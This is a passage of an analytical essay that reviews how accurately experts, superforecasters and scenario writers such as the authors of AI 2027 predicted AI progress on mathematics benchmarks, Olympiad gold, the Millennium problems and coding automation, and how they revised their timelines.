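The Hypermind crowd also missed on MMLU. Its median forecast was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his own, although he calculated that combining the methods behind two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, as he says, but they changed his mind about experts. He now thought experts could forecast AI well if they wrote down numbers and had some reason to care about them, and that the poor forecasts he had heard a year earlier came partly from people speaking casually.

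Some insiders had private information as well as good judgement. One person who took part in two of these forecasting contests skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had experts and superforecasters forecast under the same rules, which Steinhardt's contests had not done. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar dangers. The 172 questions covered threats to humanity up to 2100 and many nearer-term topics, including AI benchmarks.

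Participants worked through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone.
2. They joined teams that contained only superforecasters or only experts, compared reasons and revised their numbers.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each merged team read another team's forecasts and reasons before its members gave their final answers.

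The institute wanted to reward good forecasts about 2050 and 2100 but could not wait that long to score them. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the institute therefore rewarded participants both for their own accuracy and for written reasons that made other participants' forecasts more accurate. It also tried bonuses for accurate meta-predictions, or forecasts of what other people will answer.

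The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. By the end, the median expert still gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. In comments on the announcement, several participants blamed the format. They had argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also unusual in that 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement takes the risk of human extinction seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

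When discussion did change people's forecasts, it did not always improve them. One question asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2030. The experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them a good deal after talking, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Both groups ended at between about $100 million and $180 million. Leading labs are estimated to have since spent well above that on single runs.

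#### How the groups scored

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The table gives the probabilities, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, that each group had assigned to the outcomes of the four main AI questions. QuALITY tests whether an AI can answer questions about passages several thousand words long.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
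|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome roughly two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so they forecast AI better, but they were still surprised. If we treat Olympiad gold as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

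The superforecasters forecast MATH scores poorly partly because they had not foreseen Minerva. Steinhardt reports that in the first stage, at about the time Minerva reached 50%, they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. The experts may simply have heard about Minerva sooner. Later in the tournament, one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

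Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts had no clear advantage overall partly because their optimism about technology made them less accurate on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts who expect more progress than outsiders do are therefore not always more accurate, even on questions in their own field.

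Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple baselines predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, but they did not beat the trend baseline.

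The institute had also hoped to use forecasters' accuracy up to 2025 to judge whose views on long-run risk to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed on whether extinction was likely, we would have some reason to prefer their view. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030 and allow a similar check on forecasts made eight years ahead.

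### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on the dangers of AI, disagreed in public about when a machine would win a gold medal. Christiano had helped invent the method of training language models from human feedback, and Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

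In a long written discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over whether AI would become steadily more useful, with investment rising along the way, or could make sudden leaps. Christiano expected steady progress. He thought that large jumps happen mostly in areas with little investment, and that AI would soon attract too much money for that. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure overall progress in AI well enough to draw a trend line through it. Christiano told him that his view ought to imply machines "quickly jumping to superhuman in lots of domains", and they looked for a question that would be settled sooner than the larger one.

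*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records two forecasts of whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

Christiano's first estimate was below 4%, and he raised it after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He thought the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard method, would be very difficult for machines. But a contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems. Some problems, particularly in geometry, can be solved by mechanical calculation that would take a student too long, and a machine would have four contests in which to get a favourable paper. He therefore put the chance of gold at 8% and the chance of solving the hardest problem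 at 4%. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest in Romania thought the same argument justified a much higher estimate, because a program could already solve most of the geometry.

Yudkowsky had much less of an argument. Christiano's post quotes him as saying he would have to "Look into Things" before he could say how far above 16% he was. His number came from his general doubt that past trends firmly limit what AI could do next.

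Christiano also proposed in advance how much the outcome should count. If a machine won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight, because he had given that outcome twice the probability. If no machine did, Christiano's weight should rise by only about a tenth, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Commenters objected that a factor of two was far too much for numbers that neither man had spent long on. Christiano agreed, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

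Some people were much more confident than either of them. A new market on the same question on Manifold, where people bet with play money, stood at 58% before one trader bet it down to 40%. Another commenter guessed that most people who worked in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. But the domain experts in the XPT later that year gave 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano's figure.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. A year later OpenAI announced a gold-medal score. According to Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, its model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reached gold at that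 contest. Both systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which was also the hardest for the students. Christiano had thought an AI was less likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, and none solved it under contest conditions that year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano described the terms slightly differently. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano clarified on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky's probability was more accurate on either reading. It is less clear that the result gave his wider view much support, because a silver one year and a gold the next looks fairly gradual, and Christiano had said beforehand that silver or bronze would not surprise him. Christiano had also written that a gold by 2025 might raise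 his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems need ingenuity but only school mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. A computer can check each answer. In late 2024 the best models solved about 2% of the problems.

At that time AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. OpenAI then announced its o3 model, which raised the record to 24%. The median forecast was 40% and the actual best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

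LEAP's panel forecast further ahead and was much less accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected the score to reach 90% by then. It reached 94% in September 2026, less than a year after the paper came out.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and took part in LEAP, expected more progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI passed the first figure a year early and had almost reached the second by September 2026. He had noticed that AI progress sped up in 2024 but was unsure whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway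 between the old trend and the new one. He had also expected that a score that rose from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to about 12%, when the equivalent step may be from 10% to 20%.

The AI Digest respondents and the LEAP experts predicted scores on the same benchmark, but the AI Digest forecast covered only about a year. The score less than doubled between o3's announcement and the end of that year. The LEAP experts had to predict how long such growth would continue. Their median forecast implied that AI would take until 2030 to solve three-quarters of the problems, but the score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months.

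### Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven open problems, some more than a century old. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Unlike benchmark problems, which have known answers, the other six had answers that nobody knew, and nobody could be sure that existing methods would find them.

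| Forecast made | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers in ESPAI | Even chance by about 2054 |
| 2025 | Experts in LEAP | 60% by 2040 |
| Summer 2026 | Leading human and AI forecasters | 5% by the end of 2026 |

ESPAI's respondents estimated when AI would solve a long-unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem, while LEAP's question also counted AI that substantially helped a person solve one. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave probabilities below 30%, and another quarter gave probabilities above 81%. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

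#### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a proof that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question had been open for about 90 years. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and sets up a vortex that spirals inward and spins ever faster, until the equations stop giving finite values. The Clay Mathematics Institute had posed the problem in four versions, two stating that flows stay smooth and two stating that they can break down, and OpenAI's system proved the second two.

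The work took about a week. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six unsolved ones. Up to 10,000 copies ran at once for about 88 hours. The system then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI's staff had better information than any outside forecaster, since they knew the model was much stronger at mathematics than anything on sale, but they were surprised too. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). They still thought the attempt was worth millions of dollars in computing, which is sensible for a prize of this size even if the chance of success is small.

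Some of the credit belongs to people outside OpenAI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with the help of both companies' models. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from their drafts. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped improve its models. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone produced by mathematicians and AI models working together.

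The September proof still stands, and on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge went further with a 79-page paper arguing that a flow can break down with no outside force, the case that most interests specialists. The new argument depends on a numerical certificate that the September proof does not need. As of late November they had not released it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

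#### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he does not yet fully understand.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that specialists confirmed that all the files compile, that the final statement is the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing unproved. They then ran it through several checking programs written in different ways. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, and Michael Rubinstein of the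 University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Clay has not awarded either prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI has said it will not claim the money. This does not affect the forecasts in the table, which were about solving a problem, not collecting the prize.

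#### How wrong the forecasts were

ESPAI's median was 28 years too late. LEAP's 60% looks much better, with a Brier score of 0.16 because the event happened, although a probability for 2040 gives little information about when before 2040 the forecaster expects the event. If the chance were the same every year from 2026 on, it would have to be about 6% a year to reach 60% by the end of 2040. The 5% that forecasters gave for 2026 is therefore close to what someone with the median LEAP expert's view might have said, and AI solved two of the problems that year.

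An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so this miss alone would not prove that anyone was badly calibrated. But it followed misses in the same direction on MATH, Olympiad gold and FrontierMath. One underestimate of how fast AI was learning mathematics would produce all of these misses, so they are not independent. Still, anyone forecasting in the summer of 2026 could have allowed for the earlier ones. FrontierMath scores were also climbing towards 94% in those months, which was a reason to think the chance was higher that year than in an average year before 2040.

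Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's success with open problems. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called it "pure fantasy". Marcus turned out to be wrong in little more than a year. Schmidt deserves credit for predicting this when he did, but he has made many public predictions about AI, and we can't tell from one success how much to trust the others.

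### What the more accurate forecasters had reasoned from

Steinhardt got MATH and MMLU about right by asking which improvements were available and how much each would add. That approach works for forecasting a benchmark a year ahead, when most of the methods already exist. It is less useful for forecasting an Olympiad result or the solution to an open problem several years ahead, and the people who were right about those relied on a more general argument about mathematics.

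*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* explains a bet that a user of the forum LessWrong made in 2023 against Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute. The user divided reasoning into intuition, meaning how good a first guess is, and search, meaning how much the answer improves with more thought. Language models already seemed able to learn good intuition from enough examples, but their search was poor. They wrote out one line of reasoning and, if it failed, started again from scratch, which left a lot of room for improvement. And because a computer can check a formal proof, a model could practise on many problems and learn from what worked, as DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

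DeepMind's silver medal in 2024 came from a system built along these lines, with proofs in Lean. OpenAI's gold in 2025 came instead from a general language model that wrote ordinary prose. The company had still trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, and had let it think for much longer before answering. The bettor was right about the result and about the value of practice and search, but gold did not require formal proofs.

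Other users accepted that AI would win but doubted that it would mean much. One compared such an AI to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays Go far better than people do but is incompetent at most real-world tasks. A former member of South Korea's Olympiad team pointed out that every Olympiad problem has a solution of about a page, and that contestants know it exists. A research problem may need a proof of any length, and the statement may be false. Two years later, Todd similarly thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He gives this as one reason his estimate for the Millennium problems was so low.

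Christiano took part in the same discussion and thought the gap was smaller. He had done both Olympiad problems and research, and judged the Olympiad significantly easier but "just not very far away" from what working scientists do. He saw time as the main difference, since the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long. A machine can attempt both a proof and a disproof, so not knowing whether a statement is true should only about double the work. He had underestimated how soon AI would win gold, but this judgement has held up well in mathematics, where the Navier–Stokes proof came 14 months after the gold medals.

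Lean helped to close that gap because a computer can reject faulty proofs at once, whereas a person would need years to sort through the thousands a model may produce before a correct one. OpenAI could therefore run 10,000 agents on one problem and still know whether they had succeeded. This gives much less reason to expect sudden success in work that a computer can't check. Even in mathematics, people still contributed in 2026. Alpöge picked a simpler version of the Riemann problem that he already understood and steered Claude towards it before Claude overtook him.

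## AI 2027 and other dated scenarios

A dated scenario is a connected story about the future, with a month or year for each development, whereas the mathematics forecasts each concerned one event or one test score. The author starts from the present, writes down what seems most likely to happen next, and then assumes it has happened when writing about the following period.

A scenario with many steps is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A list of separate probabilities is easier to score, and a mistake in one item need not affect the others. Most scenarios don't include probabilities for their events, so readers can count hits and misses or compare the pace of events, but can't calculate a Brier score.

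People write scenarios anyway because doing so forces them to work out how one event would lead to another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has written two of the best-known scenarios about AI, told Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that an outcome can seem absurd until you write out the steps and find each one reasonable, or seem plausible until you try to tell the story and can't make it work. He sees scenarios as a complement to probabilities. His colleague Eli Lifland, who took part in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that his reason was that he knew of no good scenario that followed the story all the way through.

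### "What 2026 looks like"

In *What 2026 looks like*, published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2021) described each year from 2022 to 2026. He reached most of his technical predictions by asking what people would do next with the language models they already had. A model that predicts text well can learn to write it, which makes it a chatbot. A chatbot can write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and several chatbots can check each other's work. Kokotajlo called these groups "bureaucracies", and developers now build much the same thing under the name "agent frameworks".

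| Year | Came true | Did not come true as described |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Excitement about AI grows | The US restricts chip sales to China this year, two years before he expected |
| 2023 | Training runs cost over $100 million, and revenue can cover that within about a year | |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses roughly 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | The chip shortage eases, interest in chatbots fades and AI propaganda spreads widely |
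| 2025 | Companies get better answers by letting models work for longer, and agents browse the web | Agents learn by playing games such as Diplomacy |
| 2026 | AI assistants come into wide use | Political groups move to separate internets, and assistants play video games with their users |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers the first three years in more detail. Its author, a LessWrong user, found 35 predictions and judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The fully right share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with some comments from Lifland, so the exact counts don't mean much. But the grader's impression that Kokotajlo did better on technology than on society also fits the later years.

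Kokotajlo is unsure why the propaganda did not appear on the scale he feared. He had assumed technology companies would keep trying to steer political debate, but many stopped. He also thinks there could be more propaganda than anyone can see, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. He was wrong about video games because an AI needs a great deal of expensive computation to follow a game on screen, and few customers would pay for it.

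Collier suggested that people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo's forecasts only partly fit this. He expected chip factories to open much sooner than they did, but he also expected no self-driving cars by 2026, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. He expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users, and there are now more than a billion.

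This is an impressive record for a five-year forecast, though Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky with the exact years. The essay is famous partly because it proved fairly accurate, and nobody has counted the inaccurate scenarios from 2021.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI able to do an AI researcher's job, would arrive by 2027. He also predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race with China that would lead the US government to start its own AGI project in 2027 or 2028. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a March evaluation for which Claude did most of the analysis, found investment and algorithms ahead of his forecast and benchmark scores about where he expected. Revenue was behind,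 at no more than $60 billion a year, when he had expected $100 billion by mid-2026. He also failed to foresee that Chinese companies would innovate on their own and that openly available models would stay near the frontier. Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counted eight successful predictions about technology and infrastructure by May 2026 and eight failed ones about politics and the economy. His main prediction, AGI by 2027, cannot be judged yet.

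### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used the same method for a more ambitious story. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played out how companies and governments might react, and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. The scenario mostly extends existing trends until the end of 2026. In 2027, AI begins to speed up AI research, and Kokotajlo and colleagues thought events from then on could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than they describe.

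AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help build the next. The scenario measures this help with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 4 would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast if computing power grew at its usual rate.

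| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-defined coding problems quickly but needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 does any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply | 4 |

AI 2027 calls a system like Agent-3 a superhuman coder. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. Research gets only four times faster because experiments still need computing time and someone still has to choose which ones to run. AI 2027 calls skill at choosing experiments "research taste", and people at OpenBrain remain better at it than Agent-3 for a while. With coding automated, the company can quickly build exercises to train Agent-3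 in research taste.

Once AI can do both jobs, the company no longer needs people for any step, and each model can build a better one sooner. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo said he expected this stage, the superhuman AI researcher, to follow by the middle of 2027. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. China steals Agent-2 along the way, and the story has two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain slows down.

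AI 2027 bases its date for the superhuman coder largely on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from then until AI 2027 was written. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

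#### The most likely year and the median

Most of AI 2027's authors thought its events would probably happen after 2027. They chose that year because it was the single most likely one (the mode). Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2029 and the event has a 70% chance of happening after 2027.

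Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, put the other authors' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case, with about four-fifths of possible futures slower. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Lifland's medians as 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Newspapers later overstated how far the group had moved its dates, because they compared the 2027 mode with newer results from the group's model that gave later dates.

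A reader in the LessWrong discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* raised a problem with any scenario that moves from one likely step to the next. Delays can be much longer than speed-ups, so the average time for a step is longer than the most likely time. Suppose a story has five steps, each of which most likely takes four months but takes six on average. The most likely times add up to 20 months, but the average total is 30. Lifland replied that 2027 was the most likely year in the authors' overall forecast and did not come from adding up steps. But they did write the story one period at a time, so it may still date some events too early.

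### Measuring the pace of events

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario, AI 2027, by estimating how quickly real events are moving along the path it describes. Suppose a scenario has a test score rise steadily from 40% in January to 80% in September. If the real score in September is 60%, it has only reached the scenario's level for May. Four months of the scenario's progress took eight months, so the pace is 0.5.

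In AI 2027, the rapid run from full coding automation to superintelligence begins around January 2027, about 21 months after publication. If progress stays at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), and the run begins in December 2027. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for this they put the start in mid-2028.

The first outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found in autumn 2025 that events were about one month behind the scenario. The scenario's August was only four months after publication, so events took about five months to cover four months of the scenario, a pace of about 0.8.

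#### The February 2026 grade

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
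| METR time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the forecast pace |
| Growth in computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Rising through 2025 | 17% of the forecast pace |

The METR time horizon has two results because the graph in AI 2027 contained an error, which the authors corrected in December 2025. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of their original model but well behind the curve they had published. The lower result is the fairer grade for the forecast because it compares progress with the curve that readers saw.

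The overall figure also depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which tells us less about what AI can do.

Most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions for 2025 held up. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants that could order food or book travel, but few people used them for that. Programmers found coding agents unreliable but worth having. The leading company was up to two months ahead of its rivals, a smaller lead than the three to nine months in the scenario.

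#### The summer grade

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate in August to between 70% and 90%, and used about 75% for their projections. By spring, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and the leading companies' valuations had almost reached the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026. But they had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which they had predicted badly. Part of the rise from 65% to 75% may therefore come from grading a different set of predictions.

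Kokotajlo's team made its largest error in predicting how much the public would care about AI, which it measured with a survey that showed no increase. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader trusted the survey more than the team's feeling that interest had grown, since the team spends its time with people who follow AI. The team agreed that readers should generally trust the survey more. It also passed on another critic's point that public awareness does not make AI progress faster or slower. Public awareness should count in grading the scenario as a whole, but not in estimating when AI will automate coding.

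AI 2027 has China merge its leading AI projects in mid-2026 and send most of its new chips to one enormous site, but the scenario's authors found no sign of this. They had less evidence for this forecast than for those about computing power or revenue, where they could extend a measured trend. The same was true of Kokotajlo's forecast of separate internets and Aschenbrenner's political forecasts.

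#### How to grade the speed-up from AI

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The rest of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the pace was only 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the 17% was misleading. After they published AI 2027, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that AI had been less useful at the scenario's starting point than they had thought. Suppose they first estimated the speed-up at 13% in April 2025 and forecast 25% for December, then decided that the true figures were 1% and 13%. The speed-up would have grown by 12 percentage points, as forecast. But by December it would only have reached the scenario's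 April level, so its pace would be zero.

If the speed-up started lower than forecast but grows as fast, it reaches each level a fixed number of months late. If it grows at 17% of the forecast rate, the delay gets longer every month. The first seems closer to what happened, but nobody had measured the speed-up directly, and the authors call their own figures educated guesses. In November they estimated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's contribution had moved about five months ahead of the scenario.

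### A model for the date of full coding automation

In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model to replace the one behind AI 2027. It first predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. The original version of the model worked roughly as follows:

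1. The forecaster guesses what METR time horizon an Automated Coder would need.
2. The model estimates how the time horizon grows with "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods.
3. It projects effective compute forward from trends in chips and research staff, and adds the effect of AI that helps with the research.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with different guesses for each uncertain number, which gives a range of dates.

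Each author then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out.

#### A worked extrapolation

A much simpler calculation shows which guesses matter most. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has a METR time horizon of about 3 hours at 80% success. Suppose an Automated Coder needs one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings required is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3) ≈ 9.4.

At four months per doubling, this takes a little over 37 months. The table compares that result with the results for a longer doubling time and a requirement of three work-years.

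| Time horizon required | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 9.4 | 37 months (May 2029) | 52 months (July 2030) |
| 3 work-years | 11.0 | 44 months (December 2029) | 60 months (April 2031) |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and his requirement from three years to one. In this calculation the two changes bring the date forward by almost two years, mostly because of the shorter doubling time.

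Now suppose that the trend accelerates, so that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total for n doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months,

which is about 25 months for one work-year and brings the date forward to May 2028. Three work-years would take only two months longer. Even an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 40 months. Someone who believes in this kind of acceleration therefore hardly needs to know what time horizon is required, while someone who expects steady doublings needs to know it quite precisely.

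The authors admit both weaknesses. They don't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any would be enough, since METR's tasks leave out parts of real software work. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and the data are too limited to settle the question.

#### Extrapolating the speed-up in coding

In August the authors added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If AI doubles their speed, uplift is 2. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help.

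Kokotajlo estimated that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

Nobody knows the starting value well. METR's more recent study of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average of 4, but staff may overestimate how much their own product helps them. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting value of 4 gives September 2027 and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

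Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods produced similar dates. This agreement is some evidence in their favour, but the same few people had guessed the inputs to each. They say that, with one exception, they avoided looking at the results while they chose their numbers, but that they may still have leaned towards dates they already believed.

### How the authors revised their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, had both shortened their AGI timelines by decades before it came out. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave probabilities that imply a median of about 2070, and by the end of 2022 his median was 2027. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to about 2050 in July 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and to 2031 by the time AI 2027 was published.

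Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later over the rest of 2025. METR's trial suggested that AI helped programmers less than the two forecasters had assumed. They also found errors in their first model, and their new model gave slower timelines. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. They then moved their medians for the Automated Coder earlier.

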